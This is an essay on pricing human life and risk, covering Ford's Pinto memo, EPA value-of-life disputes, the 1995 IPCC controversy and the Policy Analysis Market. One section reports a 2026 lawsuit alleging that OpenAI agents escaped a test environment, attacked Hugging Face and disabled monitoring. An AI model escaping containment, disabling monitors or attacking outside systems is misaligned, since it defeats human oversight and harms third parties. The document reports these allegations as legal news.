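This gives companies a perverse incentive to put a low value on a life. Suppose Ford's memo had valued a death at $600,000 instead of $200,000. The benefits would have come to about $122 million, still below the cost of the repair, so the recommendation would have been the same. But a jury would have heard a figure three times as large. Over many such decisions, a company that used the higher value would make more repairs and its cars would kill fewer people, yet it could expect to pay more in damages whenever it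 decided against a repair.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a published comment on the experiment with corporate memos, MacCoun found the result unsurprising after the controversy over Ford's refusal to spend $11 on each Pinto. The story of that refusal is a legend, but even an academic repeated it, and jurors have probably heard it too.

Defenders of juries can reply that jurors punish a company for its choice, not for doing the calculation. A company that has counted the expected deaths knows about them, while one that never counted may only have been careless, and California law treats these cases differently. The judges in *Grimshaw* approved punitive damages for "conscious disregard" of a probable injury, and a memo is good evidence that the disregard was conscious. Juries also see an unrepresentative set of memos, because companies usually make a repair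 when the analysis favours it, which makes a crash and a lawsuit less likely.

This reply could explain why an analysis makes punishment more likely, but not why a higher value of life leads to a larger penalty. A company that puts a higher price on its customers' lives has, if anything, shown more regard for them. The anchoring result is therefore Viscusi's best evidence that jurors respond to the number itself. But it concerns the size of penalties, and is little evidence of whether jurors object to pricing lives in principle.

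In a later experiment, reported in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the damages they awarded varied with how the companies' analysis was presented at trial. People answering a survey also have less time and hear less argument than the Grimshaw jury, which sat for six months.

Other scholars have disputed Viscusi's broader case against juries. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticized an earlier study in which Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie argued that jurors set punitive damages badly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more likely once it has happened. Multinational Monitor (1999) reported that the oil company Exxon funded work by Viscusi on punitive damages in 1998, while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez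 oil spill. The funding is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the experiments, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

Judges may react differently from juries. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than the jurors did. The jurors' errors were especially large for unlikely events that would cause great losses, and many estimates place AI catastrophe in this category.

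### Lawsuits against AI companies in November 2026

Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in November 2026 rest partly on what AI companies have said about the dangers of their work. Both rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a judge decides the case without a jury, so jurors' outrage should matter less than it did in the car cases.

On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop them developing more advanced AI. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026), the groups accuse the companies of assigning "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of everyone, and add that the companies are "not wrong".

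The groups quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25% in 2025. They also cite Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, a paper from Google DeepMind, and a risk warning from a share filing Anthropic had made two days earlier.

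Of these statements, only Amodei's gives odds, and "really, really badly" could cover many outcomes besides extinction. The others show that plaintiffs can use warnings that contain no numbers. A percentage is easier to quote, and it lets plaintiffs call the risk intolerable without estimating it themselves.

The quotations are better evidence of what the companies' leaders believed than of how dangerous AI is, so a judge will need other evidence to decide whether Amodei's 25% is accurate. Because the figure describes AI's future as a whole, Anthropic could also argue that its competitors would create much the same danger without it. The nonprofits have made that argument harder to use by suing five of the leading developers together. No defendant had filed a response as of 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

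The plaintiffs are also angry about what the companies did after they saw the danger. JB Branch of Public Citizen accused the companies of fighting regulation and then asking for help with dangers they had helped create.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over harm from an attack in July. Hundreds of the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and assured the public that it tested its models securely. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only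 when Hugging Face told it days later.

Bonta uses OpenAI's warnings as Grimshaw's lawyers used Ford's crash tests, to show that the company knew of the hazard before the harm occurred. His argument is about what OpenAI knew and did, so he doesn't need a probability of catastrophe.

Bonta also uses OpenAI's openness after the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the lawsuit cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and said its detailed public reports were part of its effort to fix it.

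### Whether silence is safer

A company that had published none of this would have given Bonta less to quote, but withholding information also carries legal risks. Bonta complains that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give full details. Florida's earlier suit accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In *Grimshaw*, the judges held that jurors could take Ford's dismissal of Copp, who said he was fired for speaking out on safety, as a sign of management's attitude to safety.

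Companies also can't easily avoid knowing about a hazard. Ford had to run crash tests to design a car, and AI developers have to test their models to improve them. Once the results exist, staff can testify about them and courts can order a company to hand them over. A value of life or a probability of disaster is much easier to omit, because a company can find and fix most faults without either. If lawyers fear these cases, they will tell staff to leave out those two figures.

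The two California suits would affect that advice differently. Under Bonta's theory, OpenAI could have issued the same warnings at little legal risk if its safeguards had worked. The nonprofits argue that no company can reliably control its most advanced systems, so taking better precautions now wouldn't protect a developer from their claim. If they win mainly because of executives' statements, the easiest response for other executives will be to stop giving odds. A ruling based on the cyberattacks and on outside experts would give them much less reason to keep quiet.

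## Disputes over the value of a statistical life at the EPA and the climate panel

US government agencies are less free than a carmaker to keep the value they place on life out of writing, because executive orders require them to publish analyses of the costs and benefits of regulations. The EPA's value of a statistical life (VSL), its rate of exchange between money and small risks of death, has therefore been easy to criticise for more than twenty years. In 2003 and 2008, people protested that the EPA had set it too low. In 2026, they protested when the agency stopped applying it to two common air pollutants.

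### The "senior death discount"

The 2003 dispute was about Clear Skies, the Bush administration's plan to cut pollution from power plants. The EPA estimated the plan's benefits in two ways. In one, it valued every life saved at $6.1 million, according to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. In the other, it used $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for people over 70, a difference the New York Times reported as 37% (Seelye and Tierney, 2003).

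When the EPA gave older lives less weight, it was following new guidelines from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews regulations for the president, according to Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003). John Graham, the official in charge of the reviews, had also given older lives less weight in a study of snowmobile pollution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. Opponents called the practice the "senior death discount". At a small protest in Los Angeles on 29 April, some demonstrators wore stickers advertising a 37% "Senior Discount".

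Christie Whitman, the head of the EPA, gave in to the objections on 7 May, telling a meeting of older people in Baltimore that "EPA will not, I repeat, not, use age-adjusted analysis in decision making." *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*, a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, credited her decision to "a firestorm of criticism from angry seniors" and called the discount for age a cynical tool for making environmental rules look less beneficial.

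The discount did make Clear Skies look less beneficial, but by much less than the headline figures suggested. The EPA's main analysis put the plan's benefits at $93 billion, and the alternative put them at $11 billion, about twice the plan's cost. Suppose that everyone the plan would save was over 70 and that saving them was its only benefit. Without the discount, each life would have counted for $3.7 million instead of $2.3 million, and the alternative total would have been:

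$11 billion × (3.7 ÷ 2.3) = $17.7 billion

The discount accounts for at most $7 billion of the $82 billion gap. The rest came from the lower value the alternative analysis gave to lives at every age, and from its other assumptions. Few people protested about these, though they reduced the estimated benefits far more than the discount did.

Grist, an environmental magazine, reported that Whitman acknowledged public anger was a major reason for the reversal, but also said that the EPA had never based a decision on the discount and that its scientific experts had never reviewed it. "I'm not in the business of putting a price on life," Whitman added. The EPA already put a price on life, however, and continued to do so, using the same price for all ages. The environmental group NRDC complained in *Cheapening the Value Of Life* that the discount had turned up again in a "sensitivity" analysis for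 a rule on diesel engines, after Graham had said the administration no longer used it.

The economists Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten defended the discount for older lives with a story about a fire chief who has to choose between rescuing old people and rescuing toddlers. Most people would save the toddlers, who have more years ahead of them. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* replied that a real town would have enough pumps for both. That reply is too quick, since no town has enough of everything, but the story still fits air pollution poorly. Old people and toddlers breathe the same air, so a rule on power plants protects both. Discounting older lives lowers the estimated benefit of the whole rule. This makes a weaker rule for everyone easier to justify, without moving any protection from the old to the young.

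Older people's fewer remaining years also don't justify the 37% discount on their own. Schelling argued that the valuation should come from the people at risk. By that standard, the discount is right only if older people would pay 37% less for the same cut in risk, but someone with ten years left may value them as highly as a younger person values forty.

### A cut that took four years to notice

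In July 2008 the Associated Press compared twelve years of EPA analyses and found that the agency had quietly lowered its VSL for everyone. From 1996 to 2003 the figure was between $7.8 million and $7.96 million in 2008 dollars, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *EPA*. In 2004 the EPA cut it to $7.15 million for a major air pollution rule. In May 2008, in a rule on trains and boats, it left out the usual adjustment for inflation, which lowered the figure to $6.9 million, 11% below where it had started. *Cosmic Markdown* (Fahrenthold, 2008) gave different amounts, $8.04 million and $7.22 million, but a similar drop.

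A cut of this size can decide whether a rule passes. The Associated Press imagined a regulation that would cost $18 billion and prevent 2,500 deaths, an example repeated in The New Republic's *Epa To America*. The benefits are:

2,500 × $7.8 million = $19.5 billion

2,500 × $6.9 million = $17.25 billion

The rule is worth its cost at the old value of a statistical life, but not at any value below $7.2 million, including the new one.

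Al McGartland, the EPA's head of economics, defended the figure as the agency's best estimate of what people would pay to reduce similar risks to themselves, according to MSNBC's *EPA knocks $900,000 off value of a life* (2008). Viscusi, whose work the EPA had partly relied on, said in the same article that the cut "doesn't make sense", because people pay more for safety as they get richer and no study had found Americans willing to pay less. The EPA's water division never adopted the cut and used $8.7 million in 2006, CBS News reported, so the agency valued a life saved from dirty water about a fifth more than one saved from dirty air.

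Viscusi (2009) disliked the cut, but in *The devaluation of life* he attributed the outcry to an irrational response to decreases, pointing out that both of the EPA's reduced values were still among the highest in the federal government. The Department of Transportation's record gives his argument some support. The department had raised its VSL twice while the EPA was cutting its own, and its figure was still lower than the EPA's, yet the scandal was about the EPA. People who cared only about how well the government protected them would have had more reason to complain about the Department of Transportation.

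But an agency that lowers its VSL without new evidence that people value safety less may be looking for a way to reject rules. A VSL that has always been low doesn't suggest the same motive. Citizens can reasonably object to such a decrease before the agency rejects any rules. In 2008, Viscusi saw no new evidence that people valued safety less. If the public made a mistake, it was overlooking the agencies whose figures had always been low.

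After these disputes the EPA proposed to rename the VSL "value of mortality risk reduction". The new name might have prevented some headlines about the price of a life, but the value of reducing a 75-year-old's risk would still have been 37% lower than a younger person's, and the value for everyone would still have fallen by 11%. Nor would a new name have updated the research behind the figure. The official VSL dated from 1997 and rested on 22 studies that Viscusi had reviewed in a book five years earlier. Resources reported that the EPA has since adjusted it for inflation and rising incomes, but not for newer research.

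### Lives in rich and poor countries

Both EPA disputes concerned people in one rich country. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, had a much angrier dispute over lives in different countries. It had asked a group of economists, led by David Pearce of University College London, to review the social costs of global warming for its second major report. *Global row over value of human life*, by the journalist Fred Pearce (1995), reports that the group valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones. The highest value was fifteen times the lowest because the group relied on willingness to pay, and people with little money cannot pay much.

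The economists estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air would do damage worth 1.5% to 2% of the world's output a year. Aubrey Meyer, who ran a small London campaign group called the Global Commons Institute, said that preventing the doubling would cost more than 2% of world output, so governments would conclude that letting it happen was cheaper. David Pearce denied that the chapter was a case for inaction and said that he had often called for action.

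Meyer's group circulated a letter protesting what it calculated as a ten-to-one ratio, and wrote of the "Economics of Genocide". Before a climate conference in Berlin that April, India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other governments that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". At an IPCC meeting in Geneva in late July, India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work contained errors, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. The meeting ended without an agreed summary. Campaigners planned to picket David Pearce's office. Pearce refused to revise the chapter and described the dispute as "scientific correctness versus political correctness".

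That description was unfair, because some of the critics' objections were about method. Meyer pointed out that the economists assumed people in poor countries would stay poor, while the IPCC's emissions forecasts assumed they would grow richer. If incomes rise, people will pay more for safety, so the economists' method implies higher values for future lives in those countries.

*A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change* (Meyer and Cooper, 1995) also showed that the economists had calculated percentage losses inconsistently. They measured damage in poor countries at local prices, which makes it look larger in dollars, but divided it by national incomes converted at ordinary exchange rates. This gave China a loss of 4.7% of national income, compared with 0.7% when both damage and income were measured at local prices. Richard Tol, one of the economists, admitted that this was a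 "slip". Since the correction lowered the estimate for China, Meyer and Cooper were not simply picking arguments that raised the total.

### What the chapter said and what governments approved

Under the IPCC's rules, governments had to agree on the summary, but it also had to reflect the economists' chapter. The economists would not change the chapter, and the governments would not accept a summary that endorsed it, so the final summary reported the estimates without endorsing them.

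In the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, governments agreed that there was "no consensus about how to value statistical lives" or how to add them up across countries. They said that the value of life "has meaning beyond monetary valuation", and that some people object on ethical grounds to pricing the risk of death. They gave climate damage as "a few per cent" of world output rather than the narrower 1.5% to 2%. They warned that almost all the studies had valued lives in developing countries below lives in developed ones.

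Some accounts exaggerate how much the governments won. The governments seem to have changed how the calculation was described, but not the calculation itself. Times Higher Education reported that, according to the summary, the economists would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally. The approved text says only that using rich countries' values everywhere would increase the damage "several times", without concluding whether cutting emissions would then be worth the cost. Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?* says the authors had to redo their analysis. That is hard to reconcile with David Pearce's refusal, or with the summary, which still describes the studies as valuing lives unequally.

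### How equal values change the total

The effect of equal values depends on which equal value is chosen. Suppose that warming kills 10,000 people a year in rich countries and 90,000 in poor ones, and that nothing else is damaged. (These death counts are invented, but the two values of life are the ones in the 1995 dispute.)

| Value of each life | Damage in rich countries | Damage in poor countries | World total | Poor countries' share |
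|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in rich countries, $100,000 in poor ones | $15 billion | $9 billion | $24 billion | 38% |
| The average, $240,000, everywhere | $2.4 billion | $21.6 billion | $24 billion | 90% |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $15 billion | $135 billion | $150 billion | 90% |

David Pearce said that averaging the values would make little difference to the overall conclusions. The second row shows that he was right about the world total, but averaging does change how the damage is divided between rich and poor countries. With unequal values, poor countries suffer 90% of the deaths but only 38% of the monetary damage, so a government that looked only at the money would think warming was mainly a problem for rich countries.

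The developing countries preferred the higher value for everyone. Meyer and Cooper calculated how this would change an estimate by Samuel Fankhauser, one of the economists on Pearce's team. They first raised his figures to allow for faster warming, which gave yearly damage of $325 billion in rich countries and $160 billion elsewhere, or $485 billion in all. Valuing every life at $1.5 million left the damage in rich countries unchanged but raised the damage elsewhere to $514 billion. The world total became $838 billion, about 1.7 times as much.

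The increase is smaller than in the invented example because Fankhauser also counted damage to things like farmland and wetlands, which doesn't depend on the value of a life. It still matters to Meyer's argument. If the economists' original damage estimate of 1.5% to 2% of world output grew by the same proportion, it would become 2.6% to 3.5%, and preventing the damage for a little over 2% would look worthwhile.

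Meyer and Cooper's remaining changes had a much larger effect. After they also applied rich countries' prices to other kinds of damage and added deaths and illnesses that Fankhauser had left out, the total came to $11.2 trillion, or 53% of world output. Most of the increase came from an assumed five million extra deaths a year from malnutrition. To be cautious, they had halved another study's forecast of ten million. The figure was very speculative, but Fankhauser had in effect assumed no such deaths. The number of deaths affected the total more than the price of a life, which the campaign had concentrated on.

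Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1998) later answered their critics in *Extensions and alternatives to climate change impact valuation* and agreed that the damage estimates were "quite sensitive" to assumptions of this kind. The practice was changing by then. *The Use of Average Damages*, from the IPCC's 2001 report, described using one average value of a statistical life, about $1 million, for every country. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) referred to this as a recommendation to treat all human beings as equal.

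Economists can justify the average without abandoning willingness to pay. They assume that an extra dollar does more good for a poor person, in inverse proportion to income. If a person's VSL is proportional to income, the two effects cancel:

Weighted VSL = (k × income) × (average income ÷ income) = k × average income

Here k is the number of years' income at which people value a statistical life. The person's own income cancels out, so everyone's life gets the same value. The IPCC acknowledged that the result is no longer what individuals would pay. It combines their choices with a judgement about fairness, which the 1995 chapter lacked.

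### The case against pricing life in policy, and the replies

Meyer's campaign supplied a corrected price, but he and Cooper didn't believe in pricing climate damage at all. They called for climate policy to drop cost-benefit analysis and return to political negotiation. Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, made a broader case against cost-benefit analysis in their 2004 book *Priceless*.

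Ackerman and Heinzerling objected to the idea that a regulator prices only risks. When a million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of death, one of them is likely to die, so the regulator is pricing a life as well. They also objected to basing the prices on the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. A worker who takes such a job may have had few other choices but has at least accepted something, unlike a child who breathes polluted air. And they thought that citizens who decide together what dangers to allow are doing something different from shopping, so adding up what people would pay is the wrong way to decide what a country should do.

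The point about consent is strongest when one group imposes a risk on another. Meyer and Cooper argued that in such cases economists should ask how much compensation people would accept for the harm, because poverty would not limit the victims' answers. In their view, rich countries had caused most of the warming and so should not be able to cite low incomes elsewhere as a reason to treat the harm as small.

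Meyer and Cooper asked a few people in Britain what lump sum they would accept for an increased risk of malaria. The replies ran from £5,000 to £1 million, which shows how hard the question is to answer. They also reported that when surveys ask what people would pay, 30% or more of respondents commonly refuse to answer or give a protest answer. People reject the whole exercise when the danger is high enough, they noted, which makes it hard to apply to human extinction by AI.

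Viscusi's main reply to critics of the VSL is that an agency cannot avoid trade-offs by refusing to state them. If it spends $50 million to prevent one death when the same money could have prevented five, four more people die because of that choice. He also argues that the VSL has made regulation stricter, because agencies often valued deaths at much lower figures before they adopted it, such as the $200,000 in the Ford memo.

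Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory reviews from 2009 to 2012, argues that a lower VSL for poor people respects their own priorities. He reasons that if a rule raises water bills to remove a tiny risk, and customers would rather keep the money, the rule harms the people it is meant to help. Similarly, forcing citizens of a poor country to buy safety at American prices would leave them less money for food or schools, which may protect them better.

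Sunstein's argument works when the people who get the protection also pay for it, and he accepts that it is weaker when someone else pays. Climate change is mostly the second kind of case, because polluters would bear much of the cost of cutting emissions. A higher value for Indian lives would therefore not take money from Indian families. The EPA had long given every American the same value, rich or poor, without the result David Pearce warned of if everyone were valued equally, that "We would end up allocating all our national income to life-saving". A poor country would be ruined if it had to pay for safety at rich countries' prices out of its own budget, but nobody in Geneva had proposed that.

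Sunstein supported the idea behind the senior discount. He argued that regulators should count years of life saved instead of lives, since a rule that gives children sixty more years does more good than one that gives older people five. This treats nobody unfairly over a lifetime, because every old person was once young. His argument is better than the 37% figure because it explains the difference and leads to a number that others can check. Its weakness, as in the fire chief's story, is that an air pollution rule rarely offers a choice between saving children and saving older people.

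These replies show that prices can be useful and can even lead to more protection. But they do not answer Ackerman and Heinzerling's complaint about people who never agreed to a risk, or mean that every decision must depend on a price. An agency could count the deaths each rule would prevent, state the rule's cost, and leave officials to defend their choice. RAND's economists eventually did something close to this with pilots' lives. Whether this would protect people better depends on how officials treat harms without a price.

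### When the price disappears

In January 2026, the EPA issued a new rule on emissions from gas turbines, such as those in power plants, and announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Both pollutants make people ill, and fine particles can cause early death. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the EPA's analysis to 12 January. The rule was published in the Federal Register three days later and met "reactions of outrage", according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), a law firm advisory.

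The EPA said it left out the money value of health effects because the evidence was weak, and did not claim that pricing lives was wrong. It wrote that its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions are much lower. It said it would resume the practice once it trusted its models. In Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), a spokesperson insisted that leaving out the money value "DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact".

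Doubt about the models is a legitimate reason for caution, but it would usually lead an agency to publish a wide range, as the EPA had already done. In 2024 it estimated these benefits for an earlier version of the turbine rule at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*. The high figure is more than three times the low one, which hardly suggests false precision. Although forecasts of costs are uncertain too, the agency applied its new caution only to benefits. It still gave industry's costs in money, at roughly $22.6 million a year, as reported in Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*.

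The pattern fits a preference for lighter regulation better than it fits scientific doubt alone. It does not fit moral offence at all, since the people who were offended wanted the price restored. Environmental groups attacked the EPA in 2003 for putting too low a price on older lives, and critics attacked it in 2026 for using no price at all. These objections are consistent because both changes made cleaner air look less valuable, and many of the people who objected to the price probably cared more about the air than about the pricing itself.

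It is harder to tell whether the change weakened this rule. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reported that the rule weakened limits on turbines, while Health Policy Watch reported that it slightly strengthened the limits on nitrogen oxides. Both may be right, since a rule can be stricter than the one it replaces but looser than an earlier draft. One rule is too little evidence to show what the EPA would have done with the price still in place.

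*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a critique from the economics research institute Resources for the Future, objects that the agency's new analysis considers only the cost to industry. If officials subtract costs from benefits without putting a number on the benefits, every rule shows a net loss. Howard (2014) made the same complaint in *Omitted Damages* about the US government's social cost of carbon, its estimate of the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. The government had raised the figure from $24 to $37, but its models left out many effects of climate change, "effectively valuing them at zero", as RAND's analysts had done with bomber crews' lives. Howard concluded that $37 was a lower bound. His report came from a project of environmental groups, which had an interest in a higher number, but omitting a harm does lower the total.

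Officials don't always treat something without a price as worth zero, though. The law bars cost-benefit analysis in setting national air quality standards, so the benefits of those standards count without a price. Meyer and Cooper also pointed out that governments did not use cost-benefit analysis when they agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. In both cases officials had another reason to act, such as a legal duty or an agreement that the harm had to stop. Removing the price is risky when officials still compare costs with benefits but have no value for one of them.

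The effect also depends on whether the agency removes its estimates of deaths too. At $10 million a statistical life, the turbine rule would justify its cost of $22.6 million a year if it prevented three deaths a year. A reader who thinks $10 million is too low, or who refuses to price a life at all, could still judge the rule by the number of deaths it prevents. But the EPA committed only to counting emissions, and a reader who knows how many tons of pollution a rule prevents cannot tell how many people it saves.

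## Betting on disasters, from the Policy Analysis Market to the rules of 2026

The US Defense Department cancelled the Policy Analysis Market (PAM) in July 2003, a day after two senators accused the department of planning to take bets on terrorist attacks. PAM never produced any figures, whereas the EPA and the climate panel had already worked out theirs when people objected.

The Policy Analysis Market (PAM) was planned as a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 if a government falls by December trades at 30 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at roughly 30%. Anyone who thinks the chance is 40% can expect to profit by buying, and their buying pushes the price up. The market produces a probability, but it also lets people make money when the government falls, and some who accept forecasts of disasters may object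 to that.

### What traders would have bet on

DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for speculative research, paid for the Policy Analysis Market (PAM). Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design it, recounts its history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. In 2000 Michael Foster, who ran a quantum computing programme at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA to find out whether prediction markets could help with defence problems. Such markets had already beaten other forecasts of elections, film sales and printer sales. Net Exchange, founded by the Caltech professor John Ledyard, was one of two firms that won contracts. It brought in Hanson and David Porter from George Mason University.

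The team wanted to forecast political and military instability around the world, but it settled for eight countries in the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit charged a high price to judge afterwards how unstable each country had been. For each quarter, traders would predict each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth, as well as US military activity and financial involvement there. They would also predict some wider quantities, such as US economic output, world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism. This required about a hundred basic markets.

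The designers cared most about combinations of these. An official could compare the price of unrest in Saudi Arabia if American troops left with the price if they stayed, and see what traders expected oil prices to do in each case. That would be more useful than the odds of unrest alone, but it requires many prices. Eight yes-or-no questions have 256 possible combinations of answers, and two traders will rarely want to trade the same combination at the same time. In an early trial, a dozen students trading for real money over a few days made only about a dozen trades.

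Net Exchange dealt with this by building an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade any combination at a quoted price. In laboratory tests, six traders set the 255 independent prices needed for eight questions in five minutes, and the market maker was more accurate than the other methods the team tried. The program loses money to well-informed traders, so someone has to subsidise it. PAM had $50,000 for this, so the designers limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. They planned to start on 1 September 2003 with a hundred testers, each given $100 to trade with, and to admit the public on 1 January 2004.

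Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange, built a website to attract traders. Its faint background showed a sample trading screen, and Polk included two colourful examples of miscellaneous contracts, one on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and one on a missile attack from North Korea.

### 28 and 29 July 2003

On Monday 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce the project. Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The next morning the Defense Department cancelled FutureMAP, the wider research programme that included PAM. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told a Senate hearing that he had learned of the market from the newspaper.

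According to Hanson, nobody in Congress used the intervening day to ask the designers whether the accusation was true, or whether they could remove the offensive parts. DARPA said nothing in the project's defence. Registration for testers would have opened that Friday. John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office responsible for FutureMAP, left soon afterwards, and within about two months all the office's research had ended.

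Hanson calls the senators' accusation false. The planned markets were mostly about quarterly levels of unrest, fighting and casualties, and none of the main ones was about an individual attack. But the designers had not yet chosen the miscellaneous contracts, and the only examples they had shown the public were an assassination and a missile strike. DARPA had also told Congress in May that FutureMAP might predict a bioweapons attack on Israel. Wyden and Dorgan were wrong about what most of the market was for, but they got the idea from material that its sponsors had published.

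The speed of the cancellation and the lack of interest in a compromise are what we would expect if people saw PAM as a taboo trade-off. But Poindexter's office was already distrusted. The Senate had voted to end its funding because another of its projects, Total Information Awareness, seemed to threaten privacy, and Poindexter himself was notorious for a conviction, later overturned, for lying to Congress about the Iran-Contra affair. A more trusted office might have had time to save the project by deleting two lines from a web page. The episode shows that offence at a bet can help to end a project in a day, but it doesn't show that offence alone would have been enough.

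### Profiting from death

Wyden's phrase expresses the simplest objection, that nobody should make money from an atrocity. Defenders of such markets can reply that people already do. Arms makers' shares often rise when war looks likely, and families collect life insurance when a relative dies. But the comparison with insurance partly supports the senators, because PAM's traders would have been betting on strangers. People once gambled on strangers' lives by taking out insurance policies on them, so since 1774 English law has required anyone who insures a life to have a stake in that person's survival.

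The small stakes meant that nobody could have grown rich from PAM, but that doesn't answer the objection that betting even $10 on a murder is wrong. A better defence is that accurate warnings might save lives, in which case refusing the bets also does harm. The strength of that defence depends on whether the market would have produced accurate warnings.

In *Terrorism*, published two days after the cancellation, the economist Joseph Stiglitz (2003) gave several reasons to think it would not. He also thought PAM was unfair. Farmers protect themselves against a fall in crop prices by using futures markets, where people agree today on a price for a later sale. Stiglitz argued that rich and sophisticated traders could similarly use PAM to insure themselves against terrorism, while other Americans stayed exposed. PAM was too small for this, since a bet of a few tens of dollars provides little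 insurance. The complaint would matter more for a full-sized market, though it applies equally to any insurance that some people can't afford.

### Terrorists as traders

A terrorist could bet on an attack and then carry it out. Stiglitz compared this to insuring a house for 110% of its value, which gives the owner a reason to burn it down. PAM's stakes were too low for the danger to be serious. Someone planning a large attack could already make far more by betting against airline shares. Plotters who bought contracts on their own attack would also push up the contracts' price and so give a warning.

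The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, warned in a June 2026 proposal that people planning an attack could instead bet that it would *not* happen. This would lower the apparent risk and draw guards away from the target. The plotters would lose the bet, but the low limit on stakes that stopped terrorists from profiting would also have made this loss trivial.

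How cheap depends on the market maker. Hanson is known for one that uses a logarithmic formula. When a trader moves the price of an event up from an old value to a new one, the trader's results are:

Gain if the event happens = b × ln(new price ÷ old price)

Loss if it doesn't = b × ln((1 − old price) ÷ (1 − new price))

Here b is a sum of money the operator chooses, and a larger b makes the price harder to move. Suppose b is $30, an invented figure that keeps bets to about the size PAM planned. Moving a price from 50% to 80% then gains the trader $14 if the event happens and loses $27 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 80% can expect to make about $6, and would expect less from stopping at any other price, so the formula rewards honesty. By symmetry, a plotter who pushes the price of an attack down from 50% to 20% loses $27 if the attack happens.

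The other traders are the main protection against such a trick. Anyone who still believes the chance is 50% can make money, on average, by pushing the price back up. Net Exchange worried about manipulation from the start and studied it in the laboratory. In a later experiment, Hanson, Porter and Ryan Oprea gave some traders a bonus for pushing the price up. Prices were no less accurate, because the other traders expected this and adjusted. But those traders had useful information about the true value. If only the plotters know anything about an attack, no one else has a good reason to correct the price.

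### What the traders could have known

In his strongest argument, Stiglitz doubted that useful knowledge of terrorist plans was spread across many people. Decades earlier, he and Sanford Grossman had studied in theory when a market price combines what many people know. Markets can do this for elections, because each voter knows how a few friends will vote, and for wheat, because each farmer knows one crop. If the people selected to trade did know about terrorist plans, Stiglitz asked, shouldn't the government investigate them rather than reward them?

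He added that anonymous traders can manipulate prices, especially when there are few of them, but that requiring traders to give their names would make people who know about terrorism afraid to trade.

Both arguments are convincing against a market in individual attacks but much weaker against most of what PAM planned to forecast. Knowledge of Jordan's economy or the stability of the Saudi government is spread among diplomats, journalists, business people and academics, none of whom would fear arrest for having it. Stiglitz, like the senators, took the two examples on the sample screen as typical of the market.

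However, his warning about markets with few participants applied to all of PAM. The students who made a dozen trades had already shown how serious the problem was. A market maker lets a single informed person trade at any time, so the price can move without many traders, but an informed person still has to take part. With a hundred testers and a hundred or so basic markets, plus all their combinations, many prices might have depended on one or two people's guesses.

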